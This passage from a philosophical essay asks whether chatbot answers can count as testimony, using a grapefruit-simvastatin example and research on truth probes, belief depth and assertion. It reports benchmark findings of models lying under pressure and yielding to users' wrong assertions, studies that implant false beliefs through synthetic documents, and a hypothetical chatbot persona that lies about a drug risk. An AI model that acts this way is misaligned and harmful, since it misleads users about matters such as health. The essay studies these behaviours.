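The result of the comparison depends on how the model's output is scored. The comparison used *cloze scoring*, which measures the probability the model assigns to the words of each answer after the question, averaged over the tokens. A model can do badly on this measure even if it would choose the right answer when asked. Suppose the question is what grapefruit juice can cause in people taking simvastatin, and the correct option is "muscle damage". The model may divide its probability among "muscle damage", "damage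 to the muscles", "muscle breakdown" and the medical term "rhabdomyolysis". The exact words of the correct option then get a low score, and a wrong option with more predictable wording could score higher. This problem largely disappears if the model is given all the options, labelled A to D, and has to answer with a letter.

Beating cloze scoring therefore doesn't show that the activations hold more information than the model would give if asked in a better way. Some or all of the gap may come from how the experimenters read the output.

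The gap was widest on TruthfulQA, where a direction found from fifty of its questions beat cloze scoring by 38 to 52 percentage points. Hidden knowledge that popular misconceptions are false would be especially important, because a model might repeat a misconception while an internal state marked it as false. But Armstrong and colleagues describe this direction as separating careful answers from overconfident ones, which it could do by detecting cautious wording.

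The direction found from science questions did not help choose among answers a model wrote itself. The experimenters had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction to pick one. The chosen answer was right 35.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model's most probable answer, which was right 36 per cent of the time. A perfect choice among the five would have been right 46.7 per cent of the time. The experimenters attributed the poor result to a difference in format, since they had found the direction using short, tidy answers.

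Another result seems to favour hidden knowledge. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained linear models on the activations of language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The linear models often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models did in their text, especially the less common statistics, and a few dozen labelled examples were enough to train them. However, the extra accuracy may come from the linear model. If a language model's activations record that a district is rural, has an ageing population and has lost a factory, a linear model can learn to combine these facts into a good estimate of the unemployment rate, even if the language model has never combined them. The estimate could then be inferred from the activations without being an opinion that the language model held but didn't express.

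Other researchers have tried to predict whether a model's answer is correct, comparing predictions from its activations with predictions from information available outside the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over the best prediction from features of the question, and for obscure questions they lowered it by 2.5 points. The paper has a good explanation for this. A model must somehow represent whether it is about to refuse a question, because it makes that choice itself. But whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness at all.

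*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found small but real gains from adding activations to information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by about 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. It rose by less than 0.005 for both on a task about whether certain identifiers existed in a database, where using the output alone had left little room for improvement. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, estimated that the model's confidence in its output accounted for about 60 per cent of what activation probes detected, on average across 14 models.

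These results make it less likely that chatbots contain a lot of accurate information that never reaches their answers, but they don't show that a truth-tracking state produces those answers. The activations near the end of the network must already contain most of what the model is about to write, so a probe applied there could do well by detecting the coming answer. Its output would then agree with the chatbot's no matter what had caused the answer.

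### How earlier text changes the state

A belief should respond to relevant evidence and ignore irrelevant remarks. Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth directions do this by placing a premise before a statement. One of their probes, trained on statements without premises, gave statements an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. The average rose to 0.78 after a supporting premise and fell to 0.24 after a contradicting one.

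Replacing the premise with an unrelated one, or with random characters, moved the probe's output about as far as a relevant premise had, so the movement may not be a sensible response to evidence. Training the probe on examples that included premises roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text, so the probes may be partly at fault. Even so, a state that moves this much after random characters is a poor candidate for a stable belief.

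The experimenters also denied some of the premises. A denial should lead a model that relies on the text to treat the premise as false, but should have no effect on a model that relies on its own evaluation. They compared two versions of OLMo 7B, an open model, one of which its developers had trained further to follow instructions. In the later layers, the version with the extra training responded more strongly to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. The experimenters suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. If so, a woman who first tells her chatbot that grapefruit juice is harmless may change the state that was supposed to make it correct her.

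Longer conversations can reverse the state altogether, as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers already filled in, and found a direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. For each question, they then calculated

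margin = score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer,

and added up the results. A positive total means that the direction still separates the answers correctly, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

In their first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked the model for the opposite of every real answer. The margin soon became negative. This could simply mean that the direction had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. So they used both ordinary and opposite-day examples to find a new direction, which remained correct in both settings.

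The new direction also reversed when they fed the model longer conversations. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin for general science questions stayed about the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about the topic fell from 78 per cent to zero, but on general factual questions it fell only from 99 to 95 per cent.

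Describing this as belief revision is implausible because nothing in these conversations gave the model a good reason to revise a belief. In another of the experiments, the model processed a debate, written by a language model, between two AIs, one of which says that it is conscious while the other denies it. The direction swung back and forth as the model processed the two sides in turn. This makes belief revision an even less plausible description, since a person who argues both sides of a question in a debating club doesn't change her mind with each speech.

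Lampinen and colleagues prefer to call it role-play. On this reading, the state represents what is true according to the character the model is playing. This also fits their finding that science-fiction stories, which are clearly labelled as fiction, changed the direction much less than conversations did. But people usually keep their own beliefs while playing a role. An actor who plays a doctor recommending grapefruit juice still knows what is on the label of her own medicine. Completing the comparison would require finding a second state in the model that still represents the original verdict while the first changes with the character. Lampinen and colleagues didn't look for one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recovered the truth by training a new probe when an old one had failed, so such a state may exist.

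If it doesn't, the model may have no settled belief on these topics. That seems especially plausible for questions about its own consciousness, on which the training text contains a wide range of opinions, and less plausible for the grapefruit warning. A conversation about holidays would probably leave the warning's position unchanged, just as the two conversations left general science statements where they were. But a long conversation in which the chatbot had played an enthusiastic juice therapist might reverse it. The reversals were weaker in a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, and a version with 4 billion changed little, so the problem may grow with model size.

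The study shows less about what causes the answers. The experimenters read the activations after the answer was in place, so they could not test whether the state had produced it. When they separately pushed activations before an answer, the same push could make the chatbot more truthful at the start of a conversation but less truthful later.

### One degree of belief behind many answers

A model's answers alone can provide evidence that they have a common cause. If a habit of caution produced the chatbot's grapefruit warning, we would have no reason to expect the warning to fit its other answers on the subject. A single state that influenced all of the answers would make them agree. The best evidence of this sort comes from Smolin and Wilder, who predicted 16 kinds of response from one inferred degree of belief.

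Their formula also gives the degree of belief at which a model is equally likely to say yes or no to a decision. The log-odds of yes are then zero, so

log-odds of z = −α / β.

If α is 0.69 and β is 1, for example, the model becomes more likely to answer yes than no when z exceeds one third, which is the right threshold for a bet at 2:1 odds. Weaker models missed the right threshold in ways that depended on the prompt's wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models tested this way, followed the instructions most closely.

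For the best models, a single request for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the full set of responses. A collection of separate habits can't easily explain this, because a habit of giving warnings wouldn't easily adjust them to the odds of a bet the model has never encountered. So the strongest models probably have something that acts as a shared degree of belief for decisions like these. Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations, however, and it is still unknown whether this is the truth direction that probes find.

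The truth-tracking state may not exist before the model starts to reason. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate stretches of reasoning about the same case, then asked for several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. If the woman's chatbot reasons before it answers, that reasoning may therefore affect the answer as much as any state that was present when it read her question.

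A chatbot can also say something that conflicts with its other answers. *The MASK Benchmark* describes a test in which experimenters asked a model each question three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no. They also gave the model a prompt with a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement when the truth was inconvenient. If the model's response to that prompt contradicted its neutral answers, they counted it as a lie.

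The study covered 30 models from early 2025 and earlier, using 1,500 examples. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of them, GPT-4o in about 45 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate when asked neutrally but, if anything, less honest under pressure. The automatic scoring agreed with human judgement in 86 per cent of the cases checked, so these rates are approximate. Current models may do better or worse.

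The models' internal states may still have influenced these false statements. A liar relies on her beliefs too, because she has to know the truth to avoid it. Suppose a juice company's chatbot tells customers on simvastatin that grapefruit is harmless. An internal state would help produce the lie if the chatbot chose this claim because the state marked it as false and convenient, but it would play no part if the chatbot merely repeated whatever its prompt seemed to call for. MASK can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could by changing the state and checking whether the chatbot's claim changed too.

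Ordinary users can put pressure on a model without meaning to. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary 2025) gave seven models, all now old, 2,000 true statements, once with a user who said "I know that this statement is factually correct" and once with a user who said it was incorrect. Compared with a neutral question, the accuracy of one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rose by over 35 per cent when the user was right and fell by nearly 30 per cent when the user was wrong. The confidence o3-mini had stated earlier averaged about 89 per cent for statements on which it kept the same verdict and 71 per cent for those on which it switched. This is what we would expect if stronger internal states are better able to withstand pressure from the user. But most of the models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged when asked neutrally than about those they had judged correctly, so the truth of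 an answer can't always explain why a model kept to it.

### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also investigate what governs a model's answers by training it to accept something false and seeing how far the falsehood spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. They had another model write tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents in which this was true, then trained Llama further on them. For comparison, they tried asserting the claim in the prompt and directly editing the weights associated with it.

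They were looking for what they call *belief depth*, which they measured in three ways. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it kept to the fact after being challenged. They also used probes to test whether its activations for the fact resembled those for genuine knowledge.

Training on documents worked well for most facts, while editing the weights directly worked badly throughout. The models trained on documents applied the facts in tasks quite unlike the documents, and often defended them through four rounds of debate with another model. A reasoning model trained in the same way mostly kept its false facts even when it reasoned at greater length. Because the effects were so broad, the training probably did more than teach the models a few sentences to repeat.

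More surprisingly, the model often abandoned the facts in the prompt when challenged, even though it used them in related tasks and an ordinary truth probe classified them as true. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true whether the model will defend it or drop it in the next message. If a probe classified the grapefruit warning as true, that would be poor evidence that the woman's chatbot would stand by the warning if she disputed it.

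Implanting also failed for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law used the false law to solve physics problems. Yet when shown a text containing the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. The model seems to have had two conflicting states, with the form of the question determining which one produced the answer.

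The experimenters then looked for a direction that would separate the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They succeeded for most of the falsehoods but failed for the most plausible ones, including all the invented events set after the model's original training had ended. Even where they succeeded, they warn against concluding that the model disbelieved the falsehood, because the direction may have picked up oddities in the artificial documents.

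In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effects of this training without repeating it for every fact. They trained the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3 on documents about thousands of false facts, each time placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat any fact placed there as something it already knew. They counted a response as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The trained models were still easier to argue out of these facts than models trained on a single fact in the usual way.

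Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behaviour like this can't show whether a model believes the fact or has only learned to act as if it does. They therefore translated activations from the middle layers into the words they corresponded to, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were prominent in the original model when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the trained model they were no more prominent for a false fact than for a true one. This is evidence that the trained model was not inwardly rejecting what it said. But the state that doesn't mark the claim as false may not be the one that produces the answer.

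Combining the two kinds of experiment would give a better test. A researcher could train a copy of the woman's chatbot on articles that say grapefruit juice is harmless with simvastatin, then push only the state for that claim back to where it was before the training. If the copy warned the woman again, removed the juice from a meal plan and gave the same advice as before on other drugs, the state would very probably be governing what it says about grapefruit. If it repeated the warning but still included the juice in the meal plan, the push would have restored the warning without restoring the belief.

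## Assertion, and who is speaking

Testimony requires an *assertion*, a speech act that presents something as true and for which other people can hold the speaker to account. So even if an internal state governed everything the woman's chatbot wrote about grapefruit juice, and therefore counted as a belief, it would not follow that anybody had told her anything. A pharmacist who knows about simvastatin might mutter the same warning in her sleep. Her husband could learn from it, as he could from reading her diary, but she hasn't told him to avoid the juice, and he couldn't accuse her of misleading him if she had been dreaming about another drug.

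For testimony to pass on knowledge, whoever makes the assertion must also believe it. Suppose a pharmacist writes a play in which a doctor warns a patient who takes simvastatin not to drink grapefruit juice. The pharmacist believes the warning but isn't giving it to anyone. The doctor is fictional, and the actor who says the line may never have heard of the drug. Someone in the audience who takes simvastatin might throw out her juice after seeing the play, but nobody who knew about the interaction has told her about it. If a hearer can gain knowledge by testimony only from a speaker who has it, a truth-tracking state in a language model can support a user's knowledge in this way only if the state belongs to whatever is speaking to the user.

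### Description and sanctions

According to Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025), something can make assertions only if those it deals with can sanction it and its outputs have the function of describing things.

A network trained only to continue text fails the requirement about description, because its output only has to be likely, and a likely continuation of a spy novel describes nothing. Butlin and Viebahn think that further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to its sources), may give the network's outputs a descriptive function. Their reasoning resembles that of Hofweber and colleagues, who think that rewarding truthful answers could turn a network's states into beliefs. If both claims are right, the same stage of training could produce both the beliefs and the descriptive outputs.

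But Butlin and Viebahn argue that even these models fail the requirement about sanctions, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. If a pharmacist wrongly tells a customer that grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin, the customer can complain, other people will stop trusting the pharmacist, and she may lose her licence. It is hard to see what would count as sanctioning a chatbot in this way.

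One reply is that people already hold chatbots to such norms. *The Inconsistency Critique* uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between a mere source and an informant. We check a mere source, such as a thermometer, for calibration but not for honesty. We challenge an informant and care whether she takes a statement back. Many users treat chatbots as informants. However, people also shout at vending machines, which are not answerable, so treating chatbots this way does not show that they are.

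Retraining is a better candidate for a sanction. If users mark the grapefruit answer as wrong, developers can use the ratings to make such answers less probable. But sanctions usually influence a pharmacist before she speaks, because she foresees them and wants to avoid them. Retraining changes the weights whether or not anything in the network foresaw it, so it looks more like recalibrating the thermometer. A model that took possible retraining into account when it chose an answer would be harder to classify.

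Alternatively, the chatbot might speak for someone who can face sanctions. Butlin and Viebahn discuss this as *proxy assertion*, in which people use an AI system to make assertions on their behalf, much as a minister uses a press officer. Legal claims, too, are made against a person or company behind the chatbot. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) explains that AI systems are not legal persons in English law, so anyone who relies on a false answer has to pursue the developer, the operator or the company that deployed the chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

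Proxy assertion makes the company the speaker, which gives the woman someone to hold to account. But possibly nobody who works there has ever thought about simvastatin. One could say that the company knows what its network has learned, as a hospital knows what is in its files. If it doesn't know this, the company makes the assertion while the state that tracks the truth is in the network, so the asserter and the believer are different.

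### Answering for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, make a more demanding version of the argument from accountability. It has three premises:

1. To assert something is to act, and in particular to commit oneself to defending the claim.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.

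They take the first two premises from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, understanding a claim means grasping what follows from it and what it excludes. Anyone who says that an object is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. What follows from a claim can include actions. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but cannot mean it, because the child has no idea that this is a reason to leave.

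Sparrow and Flenady describe the third premise as close to a consensus. Their defence of it is more controversial. They argue that we can hold something responsible only if we can make sense of its feeling remorse, and that we distinguish remorse from irritation by looking at faces and listening to tones of voice. So nothing would count as seeing remorse in a machine that looks like a filing cabinet. But they emphasise that their conclusion doesn't depend on this explanation, only on the claim that machines can't be responsible.

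They call the result a *testimony gap*, by analogy with the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. Unless a human being vouches for the machine, its outputs are worthless as evidence. They think people overlook the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machines we rely on. It may be enough that the person vouching has watched the machine perform reliably and that her peers respect her judgement, even if she can't explain how it works. But she then has to answer for its outputs and can't shift the blame to the machine.

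Outputs that no one vouches for can still be evidence, as one of Brandom's own examples shows. He describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. The parrot isn't making a claim, but he grants that anyone who knows about its habit can infer that something red is nearby. If the woman knew that her chatbot was reliable about drugs, she could reason from its answer in the same way. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is responsible for this inference. That seems right, and it means that the chatbot isn't a witness, but its answer would still give her evidence.

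Another part of their argument is now out of date. They point out that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green but can't stop when a traffic light turns red, and they treat this as evidence against its having the concept of red. But models that control robot arms can now act on what they write. This doesn't affect the premise about responsibility, because being able to stop at a red light doesn't make a machine any easier to blame when it fails to stop.

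In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton offers a compromise that distinguishes being responsive to norms from owning them. A chatbot is responsive because it corrects itself when challenged and its sentences support some inferences and rule out others. A speaker who owns a norm also treats what she says as a commitment for which others may hold her to account. Leighton argues that being responsive is enough for models to genuinely take part in language, but concedes that they don't own their claims. If testimony requires someone who answers for what she says, this argument doesn't show that models can testify.

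### Intentions and respect

Elizabeth Fricker, known for treating testimony as a source of second-hand knowledge, described chatbot output as "fake testimony" in her 2023 Oxford talk, *Real and Fake Testimony*. She starts with one person telling another something face to face, then extends the idea to letters, broadcasts and anonymous web pages, which all come from a person. On her account, a chatbot's answer falls outside even this wider category because it only imitates intentional communication. She then asks separately whether this difference in kind also changes how information can spread.

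The standard account of communicative intentions comes from Paul Grice. As Leighton sets it out, a pharmacist means something by her warning if she intends

- that the woman come to believe it,
- that the woman recognise this intention, and
- that this recognition be part of the reason why the woman believes it.

Few people would say a chatbot has intentions this elaborate. Leighton replies that people also often use language without them. A toddler who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates, and a passer-by can learn that it is raining from a note somebody scribbled absent-mindedly. These examples show that language doesn't always require Grice's intentions, but testimony still might, since the person who scribbled the note has hardly told the passer-by that it is raining.

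A defender of chatbots might also concede that they don't make assertions, but hold that we can learn from them just as we learn from people. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller compare an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement by a computer, and argue that passengers learn from both in the same way. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) acknowledges that if the computer differs only in having no intentions, refusing to call its announcement an assertion may only win a dispute about terminology. Almotahari therefore looks for a difference in how the knowledge is passed on, and identifies it as respect.

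Respect here means a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. In this sense a boxer respects his opponent's left hook. A speaker has *discursive respect* for her listener if she gives the listener's purpose in the conversation its proper weight, and so is disposed to get things right for her. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a cooperative activity, people owe respect to any partner who respects them.
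2. Nobody owes this respect to present-day language models.
3. So these models do not have discursive respect for their users.
4. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect.
5. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when communication goes well, and this takes cooperative speech.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert.

The first step rests on fairness. Someone who accepts the benefit of a partner's consideration and gives none back is, in Almotahari's word, "mooching". Almotahari also answers the objection that models have "quasi-respect", a state that plays the role of respect without being the real thing. The reply is that a state close enough to respect to play that role would also give its owner a claim to respect in return, which models lack.

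The fifth step requires only the ability to be cooperative. A surly pharmacist who gives correct answers only because she is paid to meets this requirement, since she could be cooperative if she chose, so her assertions are not a counterexample. The definition of respect raises a better objection. Suppose the chatbot adds, unprompted, that the woman can drink orange juice instead. It then seems disposed to fit its answers to her purpose. If this is discursive respect, either she owes the chatbot something after all, perhaps no more than a clear question, or the first step is false. Almotahari could answer that the chatbot doesn't deliberate about her purpose, but then the argument depends on whether models deliberate, and the point about what we owe them adds little.

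*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a conversation with a chatbot can be real even if the chatbot only simulates a mind. This does not refute Almotahari's argument, because real conversations can be uncooperative, as in a hostile cross-examination.

### Whether the words mean anything

All this assumes that the chatbot's sentence has a meaning. Sparrow and Flenady deny this in passing, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue against it at length in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

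In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's clearest example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat. They would naturally take her to be talking about the cricket bat, and on that interpretation she would be right. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. Her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though nobody else could have guessed what she intended.

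They extend the point to all words. A string of sounds or letters means nothing in itself. Conventions give it a meaning, but they differ between communities, and the speaker's intentions determine which of them apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

In the grapefruit case, suppose the woman asks about simvastatin and grapefruit juice, and the chatbot replies, "You should avoid it." If "it" means the juice, this is good advice, but if "it" means the drug, the advice could harm her. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a chatbot without intentions has said neither. They accept that its outputs seem meaningful and that people can use them to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. Their conclusion therefore counts against learning from a chatbot by testimony, but not against every way of learning from one.

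Leighton replies that maps and diagrams have no intentions either, but they can be right or wrong about where a river runs. They have content because people use them, correct them and act on them together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the mapmaker intended something by the map, whereas nobody intended anything by this particular reply about simvastatin.

The activations may offer a better reply. A researcher might find that, at the word "it", the network draws mainly on its activations for the juice, and that changing this link makes the chatbot suggest another drug instead of orange juice. Something in the network would then play part of the role of an intention, because it would determine which reading of "it" the rest of the answer follows. Whether it counts as an intention depends on whether the network has stable aims, and the case for its having beliefs is also weakest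 on that point. So we can't assume that models lack intentions while the dispute about belief is unresolved.

On a third view, the words are literally meaningless but useful because of a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who asserts things. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) finds this plausible for assertions and compares it to pointing out Orion's belt. There is no hunter in the sky, but the fiction helps people find real stars, and they rarely notice that they are using a fiction. Likewise, the woman treats the warning as though somebody had asserted it, and learns something about real juice.

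In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne reject both fictionalism and proxy assertion as accounts of whether chatbots assert. Mallory's fictionalism treats make-believe about chatbots as similar to scientific modelling. Williams and Bayne object that if every scientific model is a fiction in this sense, the contrast between a fictional asserter and a literal one means very little. They prefer to say that chatbots make "proto-assertions", as children do before they have fully learned to assert. Fictionalism also raises a problem for anyone interested in probes. If the speaker is make-believe, the truth-tracking state can't belong to the speaker, because a fictional character has no activations.

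### Moore's paradox

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it may be raining without the speaker believing it. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts that it is raining represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. If she is only reading the words aloud, the absurdity disappears. The paradox can therefore show whether a language model grasps the connection between assertion and belief.

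Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore's sentence on 12 models, 11 with public weights and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings: Moore's "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". They told the models that a woman named Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the harmless ending most often, Moore's less often and the contradiction least often, which is also how people rank them.

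Rewording the sentence didn't make any family of models accept it more often, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words. But when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned before answering and 40 points for those that didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence.

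Zheng and colleagues then investigated how the models reached these judgements. A listener who reasons about a speaker should work out the speaker's situation from her words as follows:

P(situation | words) ∝ P(situation) × P(words | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If the listener thinks Robin would never say certain words in some situation, the last term is zero, and hearing those words should rule the situation out. The experimenters described 12 situations and asked each model, in separate sets of questions, what Robin would say in each situation and which situation she was probably in, given what she had said.

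Most of the models' answers about what Robin would say fitted a *belief norm*, on which people should assert only what they believe. In one situation, like standing on a glass skywalk, Robin has good evidence that the skywalk is safe, but the sight of the drop stops her believing it. A rival norm, which requires only good evidence, would let her say that it is safe and even add that she doesn't believe it, while the belief norm would let her say only that it isn't safe. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe. With reasoning, the K2 family's answers fitted both norms equally well.

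The same models often contradicted their own predictions when asked where Robin's words came from. They attributed Moore's sentence to situations in which they had predicted that Robin would never say it. With reasoning switched on, each model family did this for between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations it should have ruled out, a higher rate than without reasoning.

When the question gave no context, 70 per cent of the models' reasoning texts cited Moore's paradox or a rule that assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None of the 1,741 texts, in any context, worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to recognise which sentences are odd without working out what assertion requires of the speaker, though they caution that reasoning texts may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

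Because every question was about Robin, the experiment can't show whether a model's statements follow its own beliefs. It does show that a model can state the norm of assertion correctly without applying it consistently, so a chatbot that can explain the norm may still not be subject to it.

A chatbot may also come close to producing Moore's sentence. If the woman asks hers whether it believes the grapefruit warning, it may reply that it is a language model and has no beliefs. It has then told her that she should avoid the juice and that it doesn't believe she should. It may have been only reciting the warning, like Robin with her worksheet. It may instead have been reciting the denial, which is plausible because Šekrst traced a similar denial of consciousness to the small set of example dialogues used in training. Or both sentences may be acceptable, because "I" refers to the assistant and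 the state that produced the warning belongs to the network.

### The network, the conversation and the character

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the speaker is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the reasoning. The speaker is not the weights alone, because they are numbers that produce no answer until a machine runs them. It is not a particular machine either, because one machine handles many conversations at once, and one conversation can move between machines without the user noticing. It is also not a "virtual instance", meaning one continuous running of the model across several machines, because a company can switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same interlocutor.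 That leaves a *thread*, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before.

A virtual entity can still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is real even though it also runs on many machines around the world.

Chalmers attributes *quasi-beliefs* to threads. A system quasi-believes a claim if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would treat it as believing that claim. Interpretationists offer the same definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers offers it only as the meaning of a new word. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. We can attribute a quasi-belief in the grapefruit warning to the woman's chatbot from its behaviour alone, without using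 probes. But if a speaker has to know that what she says is true, she has to believe it, and a quasi-belief counts as a belief only if interpretationism is true.

Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, so they look more like predictions about what text should come next than psychological states. He also doubts that threads hold together, because a program could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token, and he expects the result would still read smoothly. He suggests that if threads exist at all, each lasts only one token. For testimony, this would mean that nothing in the system ever said a whole sentence, and that nobody told the woman to avoid grapefruit juice.

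Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, find more unity in the processing. As a network produces each token, it draws on what it computed for earlier ones, and they think this connects the steps somewhat as memory connects a person's thoughts. They use this to defend the virtual instance as a candidate for a mind. But they also take seriously two views on which the mind is a *persona*, a character the network has learned to produce. On one view, the mind is the persona as it appears in a single running instance, and on the other, it is the persona as it belongs to the model in general.

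In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Murray Shanahan also separates the network from its characters, describing the network as a simulator and the characters as what it simulates. He is wary of crediting simple chatbots with beliefs, but thinks talk of belief becomes more appropriate as chatbots gain ways to check the outside world. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about characters. It argues that a character with a mind of its own emerges as the user and the network try to predict each other, and that it is a mistake to look for that mind in the network alone.

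These candidates differ over who has said what:

| Candidate speaker | The chatbot tells another user that the juice is safe | The woman starts a new chat next week | The company replaces the network during her chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | The speaker has contradicted itself | She has the same speaker | She has a new speaker |
| One conversation | Two speakers disagree | She has a new speaker | She has the same speaker |
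| The assistant, as one character in every chat | The speaker has contradicted itself | She has the same speaker | She has the same speaker, if the new network plays it the same way |

The speakers in some rows are easier to hold accountable than those in others. The woman can get a single conversation to retract its warning, but it has no track record for her to check, and she can't threaten it with later consequences. The network has a track record but can retract a claim only within a conversation. The assistant has a track record and can retract claims, although its record would include whatever different networks had written under its name.

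### A state in the network and a sentence from the character

A network can have an internal state that conflicts with what its character believes. Suppose a juice company instructs a network to play a wellness coach who sincerely believes that grapefruit juice goes with everything. When a customer on simvastatin asks, the coach says the juice is fine to drink. The network may still have an internal state that represents the drug interaction as real. It may even use that state to make the coach more convincing, as a writer who knows what is dangerous can write a more convincing quack. In this case the coach makes the false statement, even though the network has the truth-tracking state.

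The same division is possible when the answer is right. An honest assistant tells the woman to avoid the juice, and the network's state marks the interaction as real. The agreement doesn't reveal whose state it is. To find out, a researcher would need characters who are mistaken and characters who lie:

| Character | What it says about the juice | State, if it belongs to the network | State, if it belongs to the character |
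|---|---|---|---|
| An honest pharmacist | Avoid it | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| A sincere but mistaken coach | It is safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| A salesman who knows the risk and lies | It is safe | Dangerous | Dangerous |

Only the mistaken coach distinguishes the two possibilities. The liar is a useful check because a state that merely followed the words would mark the juice as safe for him too. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in long conversations are consistent with a state that belongs to the character. But they didn't compare liars with characters who were sincerely wrong, and a model could have both kinds of state.

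If the state belongs to the network and not to the assistant, the network resembles the pharmacist who wrote the play. Its state would explain why the assistant's warning is true, but the assistant would be giving a warning based on a belief that only the network has. One could reply that the network speaks through the assistant, and so is more like an essayist, who speaks in her own voice, than a novelist, who usually doesn't. This reply is most plausible where developers have trained the assistant to say whatever the network represents as true, so that a different state would have produced a different answer. It is much less plausible for the coach.

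If the state follows the character, the believer and the speaker are the same, as testimony requires. But then anyone who can write instructions for a network can create a speaker with the beliefs they want. The juice company could create a coach that believed its own false claims. The woman could learn little about such a character from the network's good record on drug interactions, and she would have to find out which character she was talking to before she could judge its advice.

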